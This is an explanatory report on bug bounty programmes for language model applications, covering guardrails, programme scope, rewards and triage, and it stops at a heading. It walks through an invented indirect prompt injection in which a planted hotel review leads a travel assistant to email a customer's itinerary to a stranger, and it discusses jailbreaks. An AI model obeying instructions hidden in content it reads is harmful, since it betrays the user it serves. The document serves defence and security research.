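# Bug bounty reports as evidence about failures in deployed language model applications

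## Language model applications, their guardrails and bug bounties

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reports of flaws in an organisation's products. It may run for years or for a few weeks. Software companies have run such programmes since the 1990s, mostly for browsers, operating systems and websites. Several AI developers now run them for products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

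Companies learn much of what they know about their products' failures from internal logs and tests, and they keep most of it private. A bug bounty report comes from someone outside the company who made the finished product misbehave and had to demonstrate it. These reports are therefore one of the few outside records of how language model applications fail in use.

### The parts of an application

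Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Ordinary software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk based on a year of testing and securing such systems at the chipmaker NVIDIA, Harang (2024) concluded that this random selection will eventually produce an unlikely output, given enough attempts.

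A language model application is a product that combines a model with other components. In a hypothetical example, a booking company offers its customers a travel assistant. A customer connects an email account so that the assistant can find flight confirmations, and asks for a hotel in Lisbon near a conference venue.

The booking company probably rents access to a model that another company built. It adds its own instructions, often called the system prompt, which are a few paragraphs of plain language that the software places before everything the customer types. They tell the model to help with travel, keep a polite tone, and not discuss other customers. The model has no information about this customer's flights or last week's hotel reviews, so the software then retrieves documents with those details and pastes them into the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

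Tools let the application act. To send an email, the model produces text in an agreed format that names the "send email" tool, a recipient and a message. Ordinary code, called the orchestration code, recognises the format and calls the mail service. Permissions determine what such calls can do, such as whether the assistant may only read the mailbox or also send from it, and whether it can access one folder or all of them. Filters check the text entering and leaving the model.

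The order in which these parts run matters for security. In Harang's account, a plain chatbot runs the model once per question. An application with retrieval runs it twice, first to look up documents and then to answer from them. In an application with tools, the model's output determines how many more times it runs, and the application feeds the result of each tool call back to it as new input. The travel assistant is of this last kind. Text that neither the customer nor the company wrote can enter at any step, and the model's next output can trigger an action.

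For that reason the model alone does not determine how bad a failure is. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database. Some failures need no attacker. Harang described company search assistants that showed employees confidential files. The retrieval component relied on each document's permissions, which people had set carelessly, and the new search was good enough to find files that nobody had come across before.

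### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

Suppose a stranger posts a review of a Lisbon hotel with a hidden instruction for AI assistants in its text. The travel assistant retrieves the review along with forty others. The model then outputs a request to look up the customer's itinerary in the mailbox, followed by a request to email it to the stranger. The mail service confirms that the customer has authorised the assistant and sends the email. The stranger now knows which hotel the customer will stay in and which nights the customer's home will be empty.

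The mail service relied on the orchestration code, which relied on the model's output, which in turn depended on a review that anyone could have written. No password leaked and no server crashed. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an application follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or an email. The case is invented, but developers warn of similar ones. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an assistant doing holiday research that reads a comment or review containing instructions that steer it to the wrong listing or towards the user's credit card details.

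In direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instructions. A customer might get the travel assistant to disregard the booking company's rules and disclose its system prompt. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce content its rules forbid, such as help with making a weapon. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. The categories overlap. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct attack, while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say it can be either a subclass of prompt injection or the goal of a prompt injection.

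Attacks differ in who carries them out and who is harmed. In the hotel review case, the user is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, the rule belongs to the company, and any harm falls later on third parties, if the content proves useful. Security specialists disagree about whether jailbreaks fall within their field. Harang's slide on jailbreaking was headed "Still not a security issue", with the qualification "Unless you really squint hard". NIST, by contrast, listed misuse as a separate attacker objective, alongside the older three of availability, integrity and privacy. This disagreement affects which reports a programme will pay for.

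### Why a model confuses instructions with data

The model receives all the travel assistant's input (company rules, customer request, reviews) as one sequence of tokens. NIST traces many of the security flaws in these applications to this lack of separate channels, and compares the problem to SQL injection, an old class of attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says he thinks the comparison with SQL injection misleads people. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. This fix doesn't work inside a language model, which doesn't distinguish commands from data and only predicts the next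 token. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can induce to act for them, as the stranger did with the travel assistant.

Is this a passing weakness or a permanent one? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it is permanent for models of the present design. Part of the argument imagines an ideal observer who examines the model's internal representation of a piece of text and guesses whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If the two sources are equally likely, the lowest error rate any observer can reach is

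$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations) to 1 (the distributions never overlap). At a distance of 0.9 the observer still errs 5% of the time. The error vanishes only at exactly 1. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that yields refusals and tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behaviour over the endless ways of encoding one request.

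The theorem is narrower than it may sound. The overlap is obvious in the model's input layer, since the word "the" has the same representation whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, without deriving it, for the deeper layers, where the model has already taken context into account. The result rules out a guarantee but gives no estimate of how often a good model will fail. It also doesn't apply to systems in which something outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead.

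Measuring how often such failures occur requires experiments. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) measured an everyday version of the confusion that involves no attacker. They built 300 editing requests in which a user pastes a text, asks for a revision, and types a stray personal remark underneath, then checked whether the remark appeared in the revised text. All 20 models they tested made the mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. In one case, the remark "I barely slept last night" became a mention of a sleepless night in the opening of a technical question.

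A blank line between the pasted text and the user's remark did not significantly improve any model's results. Explicit markers around the pasted text significantly improved the results of 19 of the 20 models. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 19.0% to 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-sol's from 32.0% to 11.7%. Adding an instruction to leave out everything outside the markers reduced both rates to zero. The experiment tested whether models mistake a user's words for document text, the reverse of the hotel review, so the rates don't directly measure injection. They do show that current models confuse who wrote what even when nobody is trying to fool them. Labelling helps a great deal with this, but an attacker would keep rewording the text until the labels failed.

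### Where the guardrails sit

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop the application from producing forbidden content or taking forbidden actions. Microsoft (2025) sorts its defences against indirect injection into those that prevent it, those that detect it, and those that limit the damage. Google describes similar defences for Gemini: a model trained on attack examples, classifiers that detect injected instructions, removal of suspicious links from the output, and requests for user confirmation. The main kinds of guardrail for the travel assistant look like this.

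| Where it sits | Typical guardrail | What it would do about the hotel review |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training to refuse forbidden requests and to rank the developer's instructions above retrieved text | Make the model likelier to ignore the hidden instruction |
| Developer's instructions | Written rules; markers around outside text | Label the review as material to summarise, not to obey |
| Input filter | Classifier that looks for injected instructions | Drop the review before it reaches the model |
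| Output filter | Checks for forbidden content, private data and suspicious links | Catch an itinerary on its way out |
| Tools | Confirmation by the user; isolated environments for running code | Show the customer the email and its recipient before it goes |
| Permissions | The least access that the task needs | Leave the assistant unable to send email at all |

The guardrails in the first three rows lower the chance that the hidden instruction takes effect, but a differently worded review might still get through. Permissions and a confirmation step that the code enforces work regardless of what the model outputs, although the confirmation step doesn't help if the customer clicks "approve" without looking. Output filters can be of either kind.

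Most of these sources treat the measures at the bottom of the table as more reliable than those at the top. Harang called guardrails, in the narrower sense of content filters, "supplementary", because the way to keep a model from leaking data is not to give it the data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Here the review is the source and the email tool is the sink. Input filters target sources, and OpenAI concedes that they usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognizing one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI says training makes ChatGPT refuse in most of the cases the company knows of. For the rest, it added a check on the sink that detects when information from a conversation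 is about to go to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user.

Limits on the sink also block some legitimate requests. David C passes on the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the travel assistant could not send any email after opening a stranger's review, so the hotel review attack would fail. But a customer also could not ask the assistant to read the reviews, pick a hotel and email the choice to a colleague. Companies want to sell that convenience, which is one reason they rely so heavily on probabilistic guardrails in practice. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection is not a problem one solves and then moves on from.

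### Who offers bounties and who hunts

Companies offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws such as guardrail failures, so that they can learn of these flaws before someone exploits them. The outsiders, called bounty hunters, search for flaws and report them under a programme's terms. Some do this for a living, and others are academics, students, or engineers working in their spare time. A company may run the programme itself or hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which hosts the rules and passes reports to the company.

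A public bug bounty programme posts its rules and accepts reports from anyone who follows them. A private programme is open only to hunters the company has invited, and it commonly asks them to keep their findings confidential. A vulnerability disclosure programme accepts reports without paying for them, though it may offer public thanks and some assurance that the company will not sue. The simplest arrangement is a security contact, which is an email address with a few lines of text.

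Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked 264 companies that build AI products for a bounty programme, a disclosure programme or a contact. They found at least one of these at 168 companies and none at the other 96. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The study relied on published documents, so some of the 96 may run private programmes, and reports to such programmes seldom become public.

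### From discovery to published total

A report passes through seven stages after a hunter sees the travel assistant send that email and before a company announces how many flaws it has dealt with.

1. Discovery. A hunter spends time on a product and finds a flaw. Hunters who search and find nothing normally file nothing.
2. Submission. The hunter writes up the flaw, with evidence that it works, and sends it to the programme.
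3. Triage. Staff at the company or the platform check whether the flaw falls within the programme's scope (the products and kinds of flaw it accepts), whether it is real, whether it is new and how severe it is. A submission that passes is a valid report. One that describes a flaw somebody has already reported is a duplicate.
4. Classification. The company files the valid report under a type of flaw and a severity rating.
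5. Payment and repair. The severity usually sets the payment. The company may fix the flaw, reduce its effects or leave it alone.
6. Disclosure. The company or the hunter publishes the details, or nobody does.
7. Counting. The company, the platform or a researcher adds reports together and publishes a total.

The travel assistant's flaw could go unrecorded at several of these points. The company might decide that model misbehavior is out of scope, or triage staff might try the review five times and fail to reproduce the flaw. The second is a real risk because a model's output varies randomly. OpenAI describes an email attack that outside researchers reported to it in 2025 and that worked half the time in testing.

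The reports that survive all seven stages bear on an ongoing debate. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language model applications for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents remain fairly few. As evidence, bounty reports fall somewhere between practitioners' worry and the short list of known attacks. Each valid report shows that someone made a product fail, but that person was looking for a failure in the hope of being paid. What can we learn from a collection of such reports about how these products fail and how secure they are?

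## Which flaws programmes ask for and pay for

Suppose a bounty hunter reports three failures in the travel assistant. A planted hotel review makes the assistant email a customer's itinerary to a stranger. A jailbreak gets it to write instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Without any attack, it tells a customer that a non-refundable room is refundable. If the booking company used the rules that Google and OpenAI publish for their own products, it would probably pay for the first report and reject the other two.

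A programme's list of valid reports depends on what the programme asked for as well as on how the product fails. The list would look the same whether the jailbreak and the wrong refund advice happened every day or once a year.

### What the policies cover

The broadest evidence on scope is a survey of 264 AI companies by Piao and colleagues, who found that 36% had no reporting channel. They drew the companies from nine product categories listed by the market research firm Gartner, including model providers, coding assistants and data platforms, and left out firms that only install a chatbot on their website. About 40% of the surveyed companies offered money for reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and another 21 companies gave only a contact address.

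Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text of those policies into 422 passages, each with a single idea, and sorted the passages by theme. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages to check that the themes were clear. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The first author sorted the rest.

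The policies contained 140 mentions of a particular kind of AI flaw, 94 of them as in scope and 46 as out of scope. These nine kinds account for most of the mentions:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access (reaching data that belongs to others) | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization (acting beyond one's permissions) | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a proprietary model) | 9 | 1 |
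| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Information disclosure through unexpected model behaviour | 7 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The remaining kinds, such as supply chain flaws and leaks of training data, add 31 mentions in scope and 12 out of scope.

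Companies are readiest to accept a flaw when they can describe it by the security property it breaks. If one customer can read another's bookings, that is a flaw whether SQL injection or a model error caused it. Piao and colleagues counted 32 mentions of such flaws, 29 of them in scope. Companies disagree much more about flaws in the model's output itself.

These counts are small. The 264 companies mentioned jailbreaking only eleven times, so nearly all of them wrote nothing about it. The counts are safer to use than the paper's percentages, which are inconsistent in places. The paper gives the acceptance rate for hallucination as 14% in one passage and 17% in another, while its counts give one in seven.

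A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its bounty policy doesn't mention AI. Piao and colleagues classed 115 companies as silent on AI. One of them, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through the tool's agent. Another 49 use a bounty platform whose submission form has categories for AI flaws, so a hunter can file such a report without knowing whether the company will consider it. Only seven companies refused AI reports outright.

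Companies gave several reasons for excluding certain kinds of AI flaw. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Five objected that hunters could not reproduce the flaw consistently. Four accepted the risk as low, and two, including OpenAI, wrote that they had no direct way to fix it. Some of these reasons concern the company's ability to deal with a report rather than the harm, so a serious flaw can still be out of scope.

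Scope also changes over time. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025 in archived copies of the policies. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Asana, which makes project management software, began accepting prompt injection in 2020. Few others followed until 2023, and then at least twenty companies changed their rules in 2024. If reports rose over those years, some of the rise must come from companies starting to ask for them.

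Companies that build their own models ask for reports of AI flaws most often. In the sample, 48% of these companies addressed AI flaws, compared with 17% of the others. The gap matters for products like the travel assistant, where the booking company pays to use another company's model. A hunter who finds a flaw there may not know which of the two companies is responsible for it, or even who developed the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that application companies either forward such reports or name their suppliers. Until they do, bug bounty reports will probably provide more evidence about ChatGPT and Gemini than about the many smaller products built on similar models.

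### The rules at Google and OpenAI

Google (2023) first published reward criteria for AI flaws in October 2023. The resulting table, in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, largely sorted attacks by whom they harmed. It covered prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account, but not jailbreaks in the hunter's own session or false answers. Extracting the system prompt counted only if the prompt held sensitive information. Google also excluded harmful uses that other tools already allowed, such as getting an answer that anyone could find online.

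In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. A report qualifies only if interaction with a language model or other generative system is integral to the problem it describes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An ordinary website flaw on a page that hosts a chatbot would belong in another programme.

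Google pays most for attacks that change a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports base rewards for these attacks of up to $20,000 in flagship products (Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail) and up to $15,000 in a standard tier that includes AI Studio and the coding agent Jules. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in both tiers and up to $10,000 in lesser products. Multipliers can raise a single reward to $30,000. The programme also covers theft of a model's parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, some kinds of phishing, unauthorised use of paid or restricted server features, and attacks that prevent other users from using the service.

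Google pays for a prompt injection when it leads to one of the listed harms, but not when the injected text only changes the model's output. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both list prompt injection among the exclusions, next to jailbreaks and alignment issues, which is easy to misread as ruling out all injections. A calendar invitation that makes Gemini write a silly poem earns nothing, while one that makes it delete the victim's files could earn the top reward. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but the orchestration code acts on the model's output only in the second. Google's record will therefore contain many more injections that reached a tool than injections that only affected the text.

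OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, alongside its older programme for conventional security flaws. The new programme accepts risks that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Its list begins with cases in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. An agent is an application that carries out tasks with tools, like the travel assistant. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around its account restrictions, and other actions by OpenAI's agents that could plausibly cause material harm.

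For agent takeovers, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The email attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, which worked in half of the tests, would only just have qualified. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, giving as examples those that produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

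In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security programme. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that, for flaws rated from medium to critical, the middle of the reward range is now on average over four times what it was. A hunter can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, and up to $100,000 before bonuses for an exceptional one. Because these increases apply to security flaws, they widen the gap between what a hunter can earn for a flaw in OpenAI's servers and for most failures of its models.

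Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the survey by Piao and colleagues, which ran to August 2025. Most of the revisions concerned rewards and how it evaluates reports. It also keeps a separate severity table for AI flaws. Anthropic asks for jailbreaks, which Google and OpenAI exclude from their standing programmes. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that work across a set of harmful biological questions. Hunters must apply or be invited, and must sign a confidentiality agreement.

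### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

Two of the three main reasons Google and OpenAI give for leaving jailbreaks out are that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who performs it and that jailbreaks may be endless. If someone talks the travel assistant into writing an insult, for example, the insult mostly affects that person. Piao and colleagues quote Google as writing that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and a programme that paid for every one could end up paying indefinitely for rewordings of the same trick.

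The third reason is that engineers cannot patch jailbreaks individually. A programmer can close a report about a missing password check by adding the check, but a model that answers a question it should have refused usually needs more training or a better classifier, and it is uncertain whether either will work when the question is reworded. OpenAI has argued that problems in models are a poor fit for bounties because they are not standalone flaws with a direct fix.

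Google's alternative is a feedback button inside the product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the button records details such as the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose problems and retrain models. This seems a sensible way to collect training data, but complaints filed this way earn no reward and don't go through a public programme, so outsiders can't count them as valid reports.

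Piao and colleagues compared the policies of the companies in their study with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. From 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, they selected those involving these companies (320 in the description of the method, 319 in the results). Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such content problems. Privacy, which the policies cover much better, accounted for 11% of the incidents.

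The comparison supports the complaint that bounty records miss a large class of harm, but it provides little evidence about jailbreaks because it sorts incidents by type of harm and doesn't show whether anyone got past a guardrail. The misinformation figure would include a chatbot that invented a scandal about a politician, whether it was answering an innocent question or somebody had tricked it, but a bounty for jailbreaks would cover only the second case.

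The incident figures are also a poor measure of how common the harms are. Piao and colleagues point out that the database relies heavily on media reports, so it favours visible, newsworthy events. Misinformation spreads in public and is often about politics, while a stolen itinerary may never come to light, and companies can quietly fix a technical flaw before anyone hears of it. The 41% could well overstate the share of content harms, but only a very large error would make the 5% look proportionate.

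Piao and colleagues could not observe private bounty programmes or companies' internal testing, and they did not examine red teaming (attacks that a company commissions on its own systems). A company that pays nothing for reports of toxic output may still have a large team working on the problem. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track content harms through dedicated reporting channels and share enough data for outsiders to study them, but they don't argue that bounties should cover these harms.

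The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further and argues that companies should pay for any flaw that could cause substantial harm, including jailbreaks that yield dangerous information. Its author considers the existing programmes too narrow and objects to OpenAI's reproducibility rule. A group trying to build a weapon needs only one useful answer, so it matters little if its jailbreak fails nine times out of ten. Injections sent in bulk can also do harm at low success rates. An email attack that works 10% of the time falls well below OpenAI's threshold, but against a thousand users it would take over about a hundred assistants.

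The companies' argument about the user's own session holds for insults but not for weapons, because a weapon would harm people outside the session. They seem to agree in practice. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme but runs occasional private campaigns on biological risks, and Anthropic's bounty has a similar focus. Both look for universal jailbreaks. This also eases the worry about endless rewordings, because a method that defeats a safeguard across a whole set of questions is much rarer than a lucky phrasing.

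Prompt injection has no complete fix either, yet most companies that mention it accept reports of it, which weakens the argument about patching. However, an injection report often reveals something engineers can change outside the model. After the hotel review attack, for example, the booking company could require confirmation before the assistant sends any email. There may be no such step to add for a jailbreak that produces dangerous text, because the text itself is the harm. An output filter can help, but it also has to recognise later versions of the attack.

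Excluding jailbreaks is a defensible way to manage a repair queue, but it is a bad basis for concluding that jailbreaks are rare or harmless. Google's decision not to pay for them was about where reports should go, and it would have made equal sense whether Gemini was very easy or very hard to jailbreak.

### How rewards direct the search

Among the products in scope, money influences where hunters look. A hunter can test the part of Gmail where an injected instruction might earn $20,000, or a minor product with a lower maximum reward. When Google announced its AI programme, it hoped the changes would help hunters focus on the "highest-impact (and highest-reward-value!) targets", as Infosecurity Magazine reports. If Gmail later has more valid reports than the minor product, that may be because hunters tested it more.

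Most companies in the survey by Piao and colleagues did not price AI flaws separately. Only 33 programmes published rewards that applied to AI flaws. Twenty of these used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. None of the 33 offered a higher top reward for AI flaws than for conventional ones.

Special events can concentrate the search even further. In April 2025 Google invited hunters to Tokyo for its first live hacking event devoted to AI. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the event led to more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. Six months later, Kotsovinos and Flynn reported that Google had paid over $430,000 in total bounties for AI-related issues. Google doesn't say whether that sum includes the Tokyo rewards. If it does, one event accounts for nearly all the money paid since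 2023, and a chart of payments by month would mostly reflect the timing of that event.

OpenAI's new rewards are likely to have similar effects. Pogorelec describes bonuses for loyal hunters and separate pools of money for short campaigns on newly launched features. If the extra money draws hunters to new features, those features will get more reports even if they have no more flaws than old ones, though they may well have more.

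Williams, summarising HackerOne's annual report in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, writes that programmes that reduce their payouts see fewer valid and severe findings. The number of valid submissions dropped at 73% of programmes, and the number of critical ones at 50%.

These figures don't establish that lower pay drives hunters away, though that is plausible. Williams doesn't give the number of programmes, the size of the cuts, or comparable figures for programmes that kept their rewards steady. Without that comparison, the 50% is hard to interpret. If a programme's critical reports rose and fell at random, they would fall in a little under half of all years, since some years would show no change. The 73% is more suggestive, though it could partly reflect a general decline across the platform. HackerOne also makes its money from bounty programmes, so it has an interest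 in persuading customers to keep rewards high.

The timing of a reward cut also makes its effect on the number of reports hard to isolate. A company that cuts rewards to save money may also narrow its scope or take longer to answer, and either change could discourage hunters. Or it may cut rewards because reports have surged, in which case the number might have fallen anyway. Google's browser programme shows that the number of reports can influence rewards. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that Google had cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their former level and was phasing out certain bonuses after a surge in AI-driven submissions. Google still expected its total payments for the year to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025.

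Isolating the effect of pay would require following similar programmes over the same period, some with pay cuts and some without, and knowing how many hours hunters spent on each. The companies and platforms have some of this information, but none of the published figures on rewards include how much effort hunters put into searching.

A programme's low payments and few reports are therefore hard to interpret. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty started in July 2025, before its public launch, and had since rewarded only six flaws. Recent payments averaged $250, the programme's minimum. The essay suggests that the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also considers that few hunters know about the programme or that OpenAI accepts too little. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why, so outsiders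 can't tell which explanation is right.

Programmes have also begun to restrict who may submit and which reports they accept. In July 2026 the code-hosting site GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. In October, Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product flaws through its programme for open-source software. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, attributes the pause to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of which Google considered invalid. The pause did not affect Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, but it will appear as a drop in the company's open-source reports for autumn 2026, even though automated tools were making flaws easier to find.

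## How a submission is proved and accepted

At many programmes, most submissions fail triage. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, an open-source tool that transfers data over the internet. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he wrote that 15% to 16% of curl's security reports turn out to be real vulnerabilities, and described this as a recovery.

Staff who triage reports on language model applications also have to allow for randomness in the model's output, which can hide a real flaw during testing.

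### The steps of triage

If a hunter reported the hotel review attack on the travel assistant, the booking company's staff would probably check first whether the report was in scope, since checking the rules takes minutes and testing can take hours. Scope can also determine who handles the report. At OpenAI, the safety and security bounty teams triage submissions to the Safety Bug Bounty and may move a report between the two programmes.

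Staff then try to reproduce the flaw by following the hunter's steps and checking whether the assistant sends the email again. GitHub requires a working proof of concept, which is a demonstration that carries out the attack, and treats a report as incomplete if it only describes what a flaw "could lead to". In a language model application, a screenshot of the conversation isn't enough, because the model's output doesn't prove what the application did. The assistant might write that it has emailed the itinerary when the orchestration code never called the mail service. A log of the tool calls would show whether the call was made, and so would the email itself, in an inbox the hunter controls.

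If the flaw is real, staff look for earlier reports of it. Two reports may use quite different text, one in a hotel review and one in a calendar invitation, and still exploit the same weakness in the orchestration code, which sends email without asking the customer. The company would probably treat them as one flaw if one repair fixed both. Duplicate jailbreaks are harder to identify because there is often no single repair to compare them by. A report also counts as a duplicate only within one company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models plausibly have the same flaw, so one method can count as new at several companies.

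Staff also assess the impact: what an attacker could achieve and who would be harmed. Their assessment depends partly on where the company thinks its responsibility ends. GitHub doesn't regard a prompt injection as a flaw if it was in content that the user chose to give to an AI tool, because the user decided to trust that content. By this rule, a customer who pasted the stranger's review into the travel assistant would have accepted the risk. The customer in the original case only asked for a hotel, and the retrieval component selected the review, so the rule shouldn't excuse the booking company. Many cases will be less clear, because customers usually know that such an assistant reads reviews, but few know that it may follow instructions in them.

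Finally, staff accept the report, reject it, close it as a duplicate or send it back for more evidence. Some programmes also have outcomes between acceptance and rejection. For example, GitHub gives merchandise instead of money when a report shows no significant security impact but still leads GitHub to change its code or documentation. A count of paid flaws would leave out the faults in these reports, even though they are real.

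### What a good report contains

How much staff can check depends on what the hunter recorded. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forms ranged from 7 fields, in the one OpenAI uses on the platform Bugcrowd, to 53, in one from the American non-profit MITRE. Recipients wanted more information to triage reports faster, while reporters wanted less work.

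Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Claude, for instance, comes in several families and versions, with or without an extended thinking mode, and people use it through Anthropic's website, Anthropic's programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to free text.

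A good report on the travel assistant would include:

- the product and, if the hunter can see it, the version of the model
- the date and time of each test
- the settings, such as the type of account, the connected tools and whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations
- a full log of what went in, what came out and which tools ran
- the number of attempts and the number of successes

The date matters because companies can change a model or a filter without changing the product's name. If staff cannot reproduce what a hunter saw a few days earlier, the hunter may have been wrong, or an update may have removed the flaw since then. Exact times also let the company find the same sessions in its own records, which may include details the hunter cannot see, such as the system prompt or an input filter's result.

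The explanation should be short even if the log is long. GitHub asks for a short summary, clear steps with evidence, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. It warns that long theoretical narratives and AI-generated filler slow triage because they bury the finding.

### Reproducing a flaw that appears only sometimes

Suppose an attack works with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that $n$ attempts all fail is

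$$(1-p)^n$$

If an attack works 10% of the time, staff who give up after ten failures would reject this real flaw with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Attacks that succeed more rarely take far more attempts to confirm.

| Success rate of the attack | Probability that ten attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
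| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Ten failed attempts to reproduce an attack are weak evidence that the report is wrong. An attack that works about a quarter of the time has roughly a one in twenty chance of failing ten times in a row.

Hunters can lead staff to think an attack is more reliable than it is, sometimes without meaning to. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, a hunter who runs a thousand attempts with a script has a 63% chance of at least one success. The log of that success looks the same as the log of an attack that works nearly every time, and only the number of attempts distinguishes them. A very low success rate doesn't make the flaw harmless, but the company needs to know the rate to judge how urgent the repair is.

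The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same, which is often false. The hunter may have tested with a full mailbox connected and the memory feature on, while staff use an empty test account. The attack might then work 30% of the time for the hunter and never for the staff, who need the hunter's settings to avoid this problem. Attempts within one conversation also aren't independent, because the model's earlier refusals and answers become part of the input for the next attempt. Staff can avoid this by starting a new conversation each time.

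### Thresholds for acceptance

OpenAI's 50% minimum for agent takeovers makes triage cheap, since five attempts will reveal a qualifying flaw at least once in 97% of cases.

Checking that a flaw meets the threshold takes more work. OpenAI's announcement of the rule doesn't specify the number of attempts. If staff made ten attempts and required five successes, an attack that works 40% of the time would pass 37% of the time, and one that works 60% of the time would fail 17% of the time. With a hundred attempts and fifty required successes, both error rates would fall below 3%. Few programmes are likely to want to make that many attempts for every report, so some decisions near the threshold will depend on chance.

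A programme can also require a method to work on many different requests. For OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), invited hunters had to find one jailbreak prompt that would get answers to all ten of a set of biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat. If each question were an independent trial, a prompt that worked on each one 10% of the time would get through all ten in a single pass only once in ten billion tries, so a success is strong evidence of a general weakness. A prompt that fails may still work on most of the questions, since even one that worked on each question 90% of the time would get through all ten in a single pass only 35% of the time.

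### The OLMo bounty at DEF CON

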